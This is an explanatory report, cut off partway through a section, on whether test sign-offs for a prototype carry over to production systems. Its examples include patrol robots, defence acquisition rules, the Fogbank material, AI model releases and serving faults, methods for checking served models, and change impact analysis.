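# Does Testing a Prototype Certify the Production System? Sign-offs, Design Changes and Re-testing

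## What a test sign-off covers

A test sign-off is a recorded decision, based on test evidence, that a system meets a stated safety or performance requirement. Engineers test one system, often a prototype, and someone with authority signs. Something other than the tested system usually enters service, such as a copy from a production line, a version with cheaper parts, a software update or a whole fleet. Armies, space agencies and manufacturers have dealt with this difference for decades, and companies that sell machine-learning models now face it too.

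A prototype's sign-off covers a changed successor only if someone can show that the differences cannot affect the requirement that was signed off. Otherwise, the successor needs its own evidence, though often far less than a repeat of the whole test programme.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, requires every test report to state that the results relate only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* concerns a laboratory that left the statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. The serial number did not replace the statement, and a written agreement with the customer would not have justified the omission either, because other readers might take the report as approval of an entire lot of products.

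In April 2026 A2LA, an American organisation that accredits laboratories, described customers who return months or years after a test and ask for new model numbers to be added to the old report. They say the hardware is identical apart from the label, the region or the firmware. That may be true, but the maker may also have substituted components or moved the factory since the test, and the laboratory has not checked. Under A2LA's reading of the standard, accreditation does not authorise a laboratory to extend a result to an untested variant. Extending it requires a technical judgement about design, components and operating conditions, which is the responsibility of the manufacturer or a body that runs a certification scheme.

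### A patrol robot, before and after production

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a firm builds a robot that patrols a depot and must stop for people. The prototype has a camera, a detector (a machine-learning model that finds people in the camera's images), a computer that runs the detector, and brakes. In the test, people walked into the prototype's path 299 times, and it stopped every time. If the approaches were independent and typical of the depot, this result supports, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below 1% per approach. The firm's safety manager then signed off on the test.

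After production began, the purchasing department found a second supplier for the camera. The engineers moved the detector to a cheaper chip and quantised it to fit, storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. The customer ordered 1,000 robots. The requirement has not changed and the signed form is still in the file, but does the sign-off still hold?

### The four parts of the claim

Whoever signs off on a test claims that a specific configuration meets a specific criterion under specific operating conditions, with a given level of confidence. A change to any of these four can void the sign-off, even if the machine itself stays the same.

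The *configuration* is the exact set of parts, software, data, settings and manufacturing processes that make up the system. Once someone has signed it off it becomes the *baseline*, against which engineers compare later changes. Settings are the easiest part to overlook. In early 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

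- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium.
- On March 26 it shipped a caching change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it was doing what it was doing.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) that capped the length of answers.

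The interface that outside developers use to reach the models directly was unaffected. Someone whose sign-off named only "Opus 4.6", one of the models involved, would have seen nothing to re-check. Testing also failed to catch the problems at first. The caching bug got past code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own daily use, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions from the prompt line, and only a later, broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. Staff had been relying on a version for testing new features, which, like a prototype, differed from the one the public used. Among other remedies, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

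*Operating conditions* are the environment, users, inputs and length of use that the signatory had in mind. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the usual method from software reliability, which calculates the overall failure rate by multiplying how often each kind of demand occurs by how often the system fails on it, then adding the results.

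failure probability = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demands that are of kind x, and F(x) is the failure rate on that kind. P depends on the site and the users, and F depends on the machine, so the overall failure rate can change even when the machine doesn't. If the robot misses 0.1% of people in lit aisles and 5% in dark ones, it fails on 0.59% of approaches in a depot where 90% of them happen in lit aisles. In a depot where 60% happen in dark aisles, the same robot fails on 3.04%, about five times as often and well above the 1% that the safety manager signed for. The same is true of language models. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so its inferred reliability shifted substantially with the assumed mix of the two.

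The *criterion* specifies what counts as success and how it is judged. If the robot had to stop at least one metre from the person and the depot's insurer now requires two, the old passes don't show that the robot meets the new rule. If the testers recorded the stopping distance each time, though, they can re-score the log without running new trials. The judging can also change. For a language-model service, Zhao would give the scoring rubric and the judge their own version numbers, because a new judge can alter the measured reliability of an unchanged service. The criterion also limits what the sign-off can show. A low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety, which requires an analysis of who could be harmed and how badly.

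*Confidence* is the strength of the evidence behind the claim. Zhao describes a hypothetical customer-support service that must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. The test estimates a rate of 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, even though the true rate may well be under the limit. The signatory can also lose confidence long after the event. If three colleagues in identical yellow vests turn out to have made all 299 approaches on one afternoon, the trials were not independent, and the prototype's record is much weaker evidence than 299 independent trials would be.

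Zhao offers his scheme as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole. The four-part claim does not depend on that validation, because it requires only that the signatory write down what the signature refers to.

### Verification, validation, qualification, acceptance and certification

People use these five words loosely, and mistaking one for another causes a lot of confusion about sign-offs. NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes them roughly as follows.

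- In *verification*, engineers confirm by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a system satisfies its specified requirements.
- In *validation*, they find out whether it does what the customer intended in the environment of use.
- In *qualification*, they show that the design meets its requirements with margin, at the extremes of the environment they expect.
- In *acceptance*, they check each unit as it comes off the line, to show that it conforms to the design they have already qualified.
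- In *certification*, an authority audits the accumulated evidence and declares the design fit for use.

The patrol robot could pass verification and still fail validation. If the requirement covers only people on foot, and half the depot's staff ride pallet trucks, 299 clean stops for pedestrians would verify the requirement, but the robot would still be dangerous in the depot.

NASA performs verification and qualification once, however many flight units it builds, "as long as the design doesn't change". This is compatible with the laboratories' rule that a result applies only to the item tested, because NASA is drawing an inference from a measurement rather than just reporting it. To support that inference, NASA tests the design beyond ordinary conditions, so that small differences between units should not matter, and then runs a smaller set of tests on every unit to catch bad workmanship.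 The robot firm's 299 approaches took place under ordinary conditions, and the firm has no acceptance test for the second unit.

Military buyers make a distinction similar to the one between verification and validation. In *developmental testing* they measure components and the system against engineering criteria. In *operational testing* they try the complete system, together with the others it works with, under realistic conditions before full-rate production. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes the American law behind operational testing, which requires a director of testing to report whether the results confirm that the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. That wording covers only the tested items, but the report informs a decision about full-rate production, and so about hundreds or thousands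 of items, most of which do not exist yet.

Programme managers have reasons not to look closely at gaps in a sign-off. They earn promotion by getting their programme to the next milestone, as the National Research Council observed, and they tend to treat deficiencies as problems that somebody will fix later. A later fix changes the design, so a manager who signs off a flawed prototype with a repair to follow is approving a system that nobody has tested.

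### Three kinds of successor

A *manufactured* successor has the same design as the prototype but is made differently. Skilled engineers may have assembled the prototype by hand, aligned its camera carefully and replaced any part that looked doubtful, while a production line worker has a few minutes and a fixture. This is why the definition of a configuration includes manufacturing processes as well as drawings. Test planners can narrow the gap before production by testing a production-representative article, an item close enough to the production version in parts, processes and software to stand for it.

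A *modified* successor has a different design. The quantised detector clearly qualifies, because every stored parameter may differ slightly from the one that ran in the test, and so may the output for any given image. The second supplier's camera is harder to classify. If the drawing specifies the camera down to its lens and sensor, the new supplier is only making the same part elsewhere. If the drawing specifies only "camera, 30 frames per second, fits this bracket", two quite different cameras can satisfy it, and the robot can end up with a different camera under the same part number. Parts lists contain many entries this loose, so an unchanged part number does not necessarily mean that the camera is unchanged.

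A *scaled* successor is larger, more numerous or used for longer than the prototype. A larger one is nearly always modified too, since few designs grow without changing. When the successor is more numerous, the sign-off can fall short even if every unit is a perfect copy of the prototype. Zhao recalls a study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that appeared, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A single installation will almost certainly never encounter such a fault, but a thousand installations together would encounter it about every five years. The patrol robot's case is worse because its test excluded only failure rates above 1% per approach. If the true rate is 0.5% and each of the 1,000 robots meets ten people a day, a fleet in which every robot conforms to the sign-off will still fail to stop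 for someone fifty times a day.

The robot's production version is a new build, a new design and a fleet all at once, and these put different parts of the claim at risk. A new build or a new design affects the configuration. A fleet brings new sites and therefore new operating conditions. It may also make the old criterion, a failure rate for one robot, the wrong one to use.

### What the test record must contain

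These comparisons require a record of what was tested. NASA wants a verification report to include the versions of the requirements, product, tools, data and equipment, the result of each verification and whether it passed or failed, and any discrepancies. It calls recording results important and often underemphasised. For laboratory reports, NIST (2018), the American standards institute, lists among other items an unambiguous identification of the test item and its condition where necessary, the method, the dates, the sampling plan where relevant, the units of measurement and the person who authorised the document. A system intended for production also needs a record of its manufacturing processes, which neither list explicitly mentions.

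An AI service needs more entries because much of what determines its behaviour sits outside the model. For Zhao, the assessed configuration includes the model's weights (its learned parameters), the system prompt, the decoding settings that govern how it picks each next word, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, the filters, the caching and the routing of requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, gives much the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It adds the provider that serves the model, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them has quantised it. It also advises testers to record whether safeguards were switched on.

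| Entry | Patrol robot | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Revision, supplier and serial number of camera, chip and brakes | Provider and any known serving details, such as quantisation |
| Software | Control software build; detector version and numerical precision | Model version, system prompt, retrieval, filters, caching, routing |
| Settings | Speed limit, detection threshold | Decoding settings, reasoning effort, safeguards on or off |
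| Making | Who assembled it, how they aligned the camera | Release build and code version |
| Test conditions | Lighting, floor, clothing, who walked and from where | Prompts, test software, user population, what resets between tasks |
| Criterion | Stopping distance and how testers measured it | Scoring rubric and version of the judge |
| Results | Every approach with its distance, and every anomaly | Full logs of inputs, outputs and scores |

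The row for test conditions can matter more than the name of the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model plays them through a *harness*, the software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

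The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline runs also differ in reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and at "none" it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Within the Standard harness alone, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. A record that lists only "GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3" could refer to any of these scores.

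Readers were misled by a comparison that spread in the press, which set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the older model had earned its 7.8% on the Standard harness, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Some of the apparent improvement between the models came from the change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, had already shown how large such an effect can be. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

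The most useful Astra score for deciding whether a sign-off holds is the one from the harness that most resembles the system going into service. The 99.9% score therefore doesn't apply to a product that is built on Astra but discards the reasoning between requests. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the harness that gives its models higher scores, but it makes a fair argument that the settings match those in its own products. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it now publishes both results with labels.

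The same goes for the robot. A file entry that reads "person detector, version 3, passed" describes both the detector that ran at full precision on the prototype's computer and the quantised one on the cheaper chip. The safety manager could compare the two detectors using that entry and find no difference.

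## Checking that what is produced is what was tested

With a good test record, the safety manager knows exactly which robot passed. The next step is to compare it with the robots the factory builds. Before production starts there are none to compare, and finding a mismatch once the line is running at full speed is very expensive. The American military therefore builds a small number first, on the real production line, and tests those.

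### Testing what the production line makes

In 1971 Congress began requiring the Department of Defense to report the results of operational tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told the armed services to assign the testing to field commands independent of a weapon's developers. As the National Academies recount, Congress added a central office in 1983 under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E refers to both the director and the office).

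The director's influence over production comes from section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which was numbered section 2399 until January 2022. A major weapons programme may not move beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational test and evaluation. The final decision to do so must also wait until the director has reported on the test and the congressional defence committees have received the report.

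Low-rate initial production is a limited first run. Under the U.S. Code, it has three purposes: to supply articles for the operational test that are in the production configuration or representative of it, to establish a production base, and to let the factory increase its rate in an orderly way. Nobody builds a trial batch of warships or military satellites, so for them the term means the smallest feasible quantity and rate that will preserve the production base.

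Several provisions of section 4171 make it harder for a programme to choose its own evidence. The director must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many articles the programme must buy for the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs that the Pentagon plans for them to do when the system is deployed in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or a reading of the design documents does not count as an operational test.

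But the law has a gap. If the department puts a system into operational use before the final decision on full production, the director need only report as soon as practicable afterwards. Soldiers may therefore use a weapon before the director has reported on it, even though full production normally has to wait for that report.

Articles from the first production run aren't always ready in time. DOT&E can then approve a production-representative article instead, through the programme's test and evaluation master plan. DOT&E's *Production Representative Test Articles* lists what the office considers:

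- whether the builders used the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full-rate production
- whether the article runs the intended production version of the software
- whether the logistics system and maintenance manuals intended for the field are in place

The programme must also describe any differences in process in enough detail for DOT&E to judge independently whether they are acceptable.

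Tools are on the list because two workers can fit the same part to the same drawing and get different results, as with the robot's hand-aligned camera. Manuals are on it because maintenance can also affect results. If the designers wipe the robot's lens every morning during the test but the manual specifies monthly wiping, they are testing the robot with a cleaner lens than customers who follow the manual will have.

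DOT&E also publishes sample test plan entries, including two for a helicopter called the Dakota. In one, the operational test uses a whole helicopter company, with five aircraft from low-rate production and the company's usual pilots, maintenance staff and support equipment. The other lists the test articles by year: two prototypes for developmental testing in fiscal year 2007, two prototypes with extra equipment for a limited user test in 2010, and the five production aircraft for the operational test in 2012. The programme can learn a good deal from prototypes, but it plans years ahead to have production aircraft for the test that informs the production decision.

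One entry describes 15 missiles called Gemini. Workers assembled them at the production facility, and their maintenance equipment is production-representative. Only the guidance module differs from the production design. It contains "white wires" that fix a problem discovered late in developmental testing, and firmware circuitry will replace them in production.

Fifteen good flights would be strong evidence for everything in the production missile except the repaired function. The tested missile performs that function with a hand-soldered wire and the production missile with firmware. Both can do the same job when everything works, but they can fail in different ways. The wire can shake loose in flight, which would make the tested missile perform worse than the production one, while the firmware can contain a timing error that no wire could have, which would make the tested missile perform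 better. The repaired function therefore needs a separate test on the production module.

The sample entry names the difference, explains why it exists and gives the planned replacement, without arguing that the difference is harmless. DOT&E, which must approve any such exception, can use this information. Simply stating that the missiles are "production-representative" would have hidden the part of the guidance module that most needed a second look.

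### First articles and the units after them

The government also buys pumps, radios and boots, few of which need a full operational test. A buyer can instead ask for a *first article*, an early example that the contractor or the government tests before the buyer accepts the rest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most American federal purchasing, covers this in *Subpart 9.3* (2026). The test is meant to ensure that the contractor can supply a product that meets all the contract's requirements. A new contractor may be unable to do so even if the design is sound and a previous contractor built it well for years.

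Under the FAR, first article testing may be appropriate in these circumstances:

- The contractor has never supplied the product to the government.
- The contractor has supplied it, but the processes or specifications have since changed, production has stopped for an extended period, or the earlier product developed a problem during its life.
- A performance specification describes the product.
- The buyer needs an approved first article to serve as a manufacturing standard.

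A long halt in production is a warning sign even if no drawings have changed, because experienced workers leave, tools wear out or are scrapped, and suppliers close. A performance specification, like the robot firm's loose description of its camera, is also a warning sign because it sets out what a product must do but leaves the maker to decide how.

Even in these circumstances, the buyer can choose whether to require the test, and has to weigh its cost and delay, the risk of going without it, and whether a cheaper method would ensure the same quality. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old rules with their recent rewrite, also sets out the exceptions. Buyers do not normally ask for a first article in research contracts, for goods normally sold on the commercial market, or for products that have to pass a separate qualification before the award. The same applies when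 complete and detailed specifications exist, unless the requirements are unusually novel or exacting.

How much a first article's approval shows about the production units depends on the contract. The buyer can require the contractor to make the first article and the production quantity at the same facility. Without that term, a contractor might build an excellent first article in its model shop and the rest somewhere else. The buyer can waive the test if the contractor has already delivered identical or similar supplies and the government accepted them, which again raises the question of what counts as similar. Approval of a first article can't change the design. If the test shows that a drawing needs correcting, the buyer must make the correction through the contract's formal procedure for changes.

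These rules exist in two versions. On 21 August 2025 the council that maintains the FAR released a rewrite of Part 9 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Agencies first adopt the new wording through their own "class deviations", as Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* explains, so the codified text and the rewrite can both be in use. The rules on first articles are numbered 9.301 to 9.308 in both versions. The rule on re-examining a qualified product moved from 9.204(i) to 9.204(b)(8). It applies when the maker has changed the design, material or processing enough to put the old qualification in doubt.

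A first article is only one unit, so even after it is approved, the factory needs acceptance tests, which look for faults in individual units or in a *lot*, a batch made under the same conditions. If the test is cheap and harmless, inspectors can run it on every unit. If it destroys the unit, as firing a missile does, they can only test a sample, and small samples often miss faults. Suppose that 5% of the robots in a large batch have a badly fitted brake. The probability that a random sample of 20 contains no bad brake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of such batches would pass.

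Testing every robot's brakes would solve that problem but wouldn't reveal a flaw in the design. If the detector can't detect people in dark aisles, all 1,000 robots will have that defect, even though they match the drawings and pass their brake tests. Only qualification of the design can find this defect, but it can't find a brake that someone fits badly on a robot built after the design was qualified. So a firm can't save money by doing a lot of one kind of test and none of the other.

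The timing of tests and approval matters too. A contractor who starts production before the buyer has approved the first article normally does so at its own risk. When the United States refurbished its B61 nuclear bombs, the customer carried the risk instead. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had not completed all the agreed tests as it prepared for full-scale production. The Air Force then asked for more tests, which NNSA planned to finish after every refurbished bomb was back in the stockpile.

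### Fogbank

GAO's report also covers the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. To refurbish it, NNSA needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The production facilities at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee were also gone, except for a pilot plant for small test quantities.

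NNSA knew in 2000 that this was one of the programme's highest risks, and it had a sensible plan. It would build the new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an alternative material. All three parts went wrong:

- The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning.
- The pilot plant lost its funding to other weapons programmes after 2003. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but GAO found that NNSA did less of it than planned.
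- NNSA dropped the alternative material at the start, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident of making it again.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to keep the work on schedule, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing Fogbank, $23 million on a revived search for an alternative, and $24 million on keeping the idle assembly plant ready. GAO pointed out that NNSA, in reviewing an earlier warhead programme, had already warned against assuming that it could repeat a past success.

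Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, published an account of the cause in their *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The new production team was seeing failures like those the original scientists had noted decades earlier, and investigators traced them to an impurity. The original purification process had left some of it in the material, where it subtly altered the structure, and a later production step depended on that altered structure. Nobody had documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. The modern purification process removed more of it, which made the final product worse.

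The purer material was at least as good as the old one by the written specification, so an inspector would have had no reason to reject it, but the specification left out the property that mattered. Once the team understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it. NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the agency's later announcements.

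In 2000 the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to any substitute because of its proven record in nuclear tests, and Los Alamos's computer models could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way. The preference was reasonable, but that record was for material that a particular plant had made by a particular process, including its impurity. Nobody could make that material in 2000, so new Fogbank was also a substitute, despite having the same name.

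Specifications are always somewhat incomplete, so a product can meet its specification and still differ from the tested one in a way that matters. The best protection is to keep samples of what passed, with records of how they were made, and to compare the new product directly with those. Pilot production also helps, because it can reveal that the product depends on something nobody thought to write down.

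### AI models that changed between test and release

AI companies can also release something different from what they tested, even though a model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly. They sometimes test one version and release another, and the systems that serve the weights can alter the model's output.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised its high position on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta had earned that position with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it did not release. The experimental version reached second place, while the released version came in at about 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement did mention an experimental chat version, but LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference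 clearer.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's o3, though it caused less controversy. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was a different one, tuned for chat and other products. It may well have been the better product, but the preview's scores could not be assumed to apply to it, and ARC Prize lists the two models separately.

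Testers sometimes choose an unrepresentative configuration on purpose. For example, an evaluator might switch off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous hacking requests, and measure how often the model attacks a simulated network. The result helps show what could happen if the filters fail, but estimating how often the released product would attack with its filters on requires testing that product.

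The weights can also be the right ones and the service still wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had degraded its Claude models during August and early September:

- The company's routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in load balancing, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
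- A misconfiguration on some servers made wildly unsuitable words more likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in the middle of English answers.
- A compiler fault sometimes discarded the most probable next word when the model was choosing one.

The compiler fault is similar to the Fogbank problem. In both cases an improvement removed something that the system depended on and nobody fully understood, an impurity in Fogbank and a workaround in the compiler case. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the system occasionally dropped the most probable word. In August they rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler.

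Anthropic's evaluations did not catch these problems when they began. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score can stay steady while some users get noticeably worse answers. The faults also affected different hardware at different rates, which made the complaints look contradictory. The company promised, among other remedies, to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. This is roughly an acceptance test for AI services, and it has to be continuous because the system can change at any time.

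### Checking a served model from outside

A customer who reaches a model over the internet can't inspect the weights being served. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and compare its answers with those from the *endpoint*, the address to which customers send requests. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, even two perfect copies will give different answers to the same prompt, so the customer has to compare distributions of answers.

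Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin worked out a practical way of doing this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the reference copy and from the endpoint. A function k(x, y), called a kernel, then scores how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they match. From these scores the tester computes the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

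MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the reference, y and y′ are independent answers from the endpoint, and E is the average. If the two sources behave identically, answers are as similar between sources as within each source, and the terms cancel. For a prompt with a one-word answer, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the reference returns "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the endpoint returns each half the time, then MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00, or 0.08.

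Real samples are small, so the estimate will rarely be exactly zero even for identical models. To see whether chance could explain the result, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the estimate, repeating this many times. If the original grouping gives a larger estimate than nearly all the random ones, the endpoint is probably serving something other than the tested model.

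With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of distortions such as quantisation, meaning it caught a typical distortion about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and her colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. Those services have surely changed since, so the count is out of date, but the method is still useful.

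A failed test shows that something differs, but not whether the difference matters. The vendor may have quantised the model, altered a setting or added a harmless instruction. A passed test is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting quantisation, and that a vendor who substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is hard to catch. The probabilities a model assigns to each word would give a tester much more information, but many services don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues also considered secure hardware that can attest to what it is running, but this requires the vendor's cooperation.

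Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took a more practical approach in 2025 because other companies were serving its Kimi K2 model with uneven results. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to each vendor's. It compares how often the models call a tool, such as a search engine, in the same situations, and checks whether the calls are in the correct format. A vendor could do well on this test even if a trivial difference in wording made it fail a strict statistical one. The verifier can also detect broken tool calls from a vendor whose answers are fluent.

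For most buyers this is the more useful kind of check, since it measures something they would notice. But the verifier covers only the behaviour Moonshot thought to include, and its standard is Moonshot's own service, although Anthropic's experience shows that a developer's own service can go wrong too. A buyer relying on a sign-off would do better to save the prompts and answers from the signed-off test and also compare later answers with those.

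### Comparing the second supplier's camera

The robot firm can now compare the original camera with the second supplier's. The safety manager gets one of the original cameras from the prototype workshop and takes several of the second supplier's from ordinary deliveries, since a sales sample may be better than what the supplier normally ships.

| What to compare | Camera on the prototype | Second supplier's camera | Finding |
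|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 30 frames per second, fits the bracket | The same | Both comply, which proves little |
| Parts | Original sensor and glass lens | Different sensor and plastic lens | Different |
| Software in the camera | Fixed exposure program | Supplier's own program, which it can update | Different, and may change again |
| Tools and process | An engineer aligned it by hand | A line worker uses a fixture | Different |
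| Upkeep | Engineers wiped the lens daily | The manual asks for a monthly wipe | Different |
| Check on each unit | Engineers inspected the picture | Supplier checks focus only | Weaker |
| Behaviour beside the original | Reference | Darker images of people at night | Different, cause unknown |

The purchasing department was right that the new camera meets the specification. By most ordinary standards it is even better, with sharper pictures and truer colours. The last row is the worrying one, and the safety manager would have missed it if they had compared only the paperwork.

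The original camera had a poor infrared filter. The depot's security lamps give off near-infrared light, which people can't see but many dark work clothes reflect strongly. Enough of this light leaked through the filter to make people stand out at night, and the detector had learned from images taken with that camera. The new camera filters the light out properly. The leak wasn't in the specification because nobody knew the robot relied on it.

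To find out whether the darker images matter, the engineers mount both cameras on one robot and record 400 night-time approaches. They run both sets of images through the original, full-precision detector, because using the quantised one would mix the effect of the new camera with the effect of quantisation. The detector finds the person in time in 398 approaches with the old camera and in 371 with the new one. It succeeds only with the old camera in 28 approaches and only with the new one in a single approach, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

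The safety manager should therefore treat the second supplier's camera as a design change, regardless of its part number. The 299 stops do not cover a robot that carries it. Fitting a leakier filter might restore the old behaviour, as putting the impurity back did for Fogbank, but the firm would then have to specify the leak and check it on every camera it buys. The differences in exposure software, alignment and upkeep would remain, and the engineers still have to work out which of the robot's functions each one could affect.

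## Tracing what a design change can affect

The safety manager now has a list of differences between the prototype and the production robot. Repeating every test for every difference would be slow and expensive, and most changes affect only part of a system. Engineers use *change impact analysis* to trace which functions, hazards and pieces of evidence a change can affect. They then repeat the tests whose results could be affected and keep the other results.

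### The procedure

Change impact analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the change, including any change to settings, manufacturing processes or operating conditions. "Cheaper chip" is too short, because it leaves out that the new chip is slower and runs hotter.
2. Follow its interfaces and shared resources. An interface is a point where one part passes data, force or power to another. Parts with no interface can still affect each other if they share a battery, a memory or a cooling fan.
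3. List the hazards and requirements that the change reaches.
4. Mark every piece of evidence that depended on the old version.
5. Decide for each marked item whether to keep it, redo the analysis, repeat the test or write a new one.

Suppose the cheaper chip takes 150 milliseconds longer than the prototype's computer to process an image. At two metres per second, the robot travels another 30 centimetres before it starts to brake. The brakes are the same, so a bench test of their force is still valid, but the stopping distances measured on the prototype are not. The chip also runs the software that controls the robot's speed. If the detector keeps the chip busy, the speed control may react late, even though its code hasn't changed.

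| Difference from the prototype | What it connects to | What could go wrong | Evidence in doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own exposure program in the camera | The detector's images | The robot misses people in poor light | All 299 stops | Fix the program's version, then repeat approaches by day and night |
| Alignment with a fixture | The detector's estimate of where a person is | The robot brakes late for someone at the edge of the aisle | Stopping distances | Measure alignment on a sample of robots and test the worst that the firm will accept |
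| Monthly wiping of the lens | The detector's images, more so each week | The robot gradually misses more people | All 299 stops, made with a clean lens | Repeat approaches with a lens that has gone a month without wiping |
| Cheaper chip | Detector, speed control, cooling | The robot brakes late | Stopping distances | Time the whole sequence from image to braking on a hot, busy chip |

Engineers are often tempted to skip from the first step to the last and repeat only the tests named after the changed part. For a new chip, they would run the chip's own tests, which it would probably pass. They would not repeat the stopping-distance tests, because those are filed under brakes.

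A marked piece of evidence may still be correct. The old stopping distances might hold for the new robot too, but the firm can't rely on them until someone has checked them.

### Which software tests can be skipped

Software engineers have worked out part of this procedure in more detail than anyone else, because they change their products so often. After a change they run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) says these can account for up to half the cost of maintaining a program, and presents a way of choosing which tests to repeat.

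They call a selection method *safe* if it picks every existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. They argue that the other tests can be skipped because, if a test makes the new program execute the same statements in the same order as the old one, and nothing else has changed, the result will be the same. A test that passed before will therefore pass again, so only tests that reach a change can reveal a fault.

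To find those tests, the engineers first record which steps of the old program each test runs. Their example is a small program with three tests. It averages the numbers in a file and returns an error if it reads a negative one.

| Step in the program | Test 1: empty file | Test 2: −1 | Test 3: 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, and check whether any numbers are left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether the number is negative | No | Yes | Yes |
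| Return an error | No | Yes | No |
| Process the number and go on to the next | No | No | Yes |
| Return the average | Yes | No | Yes |

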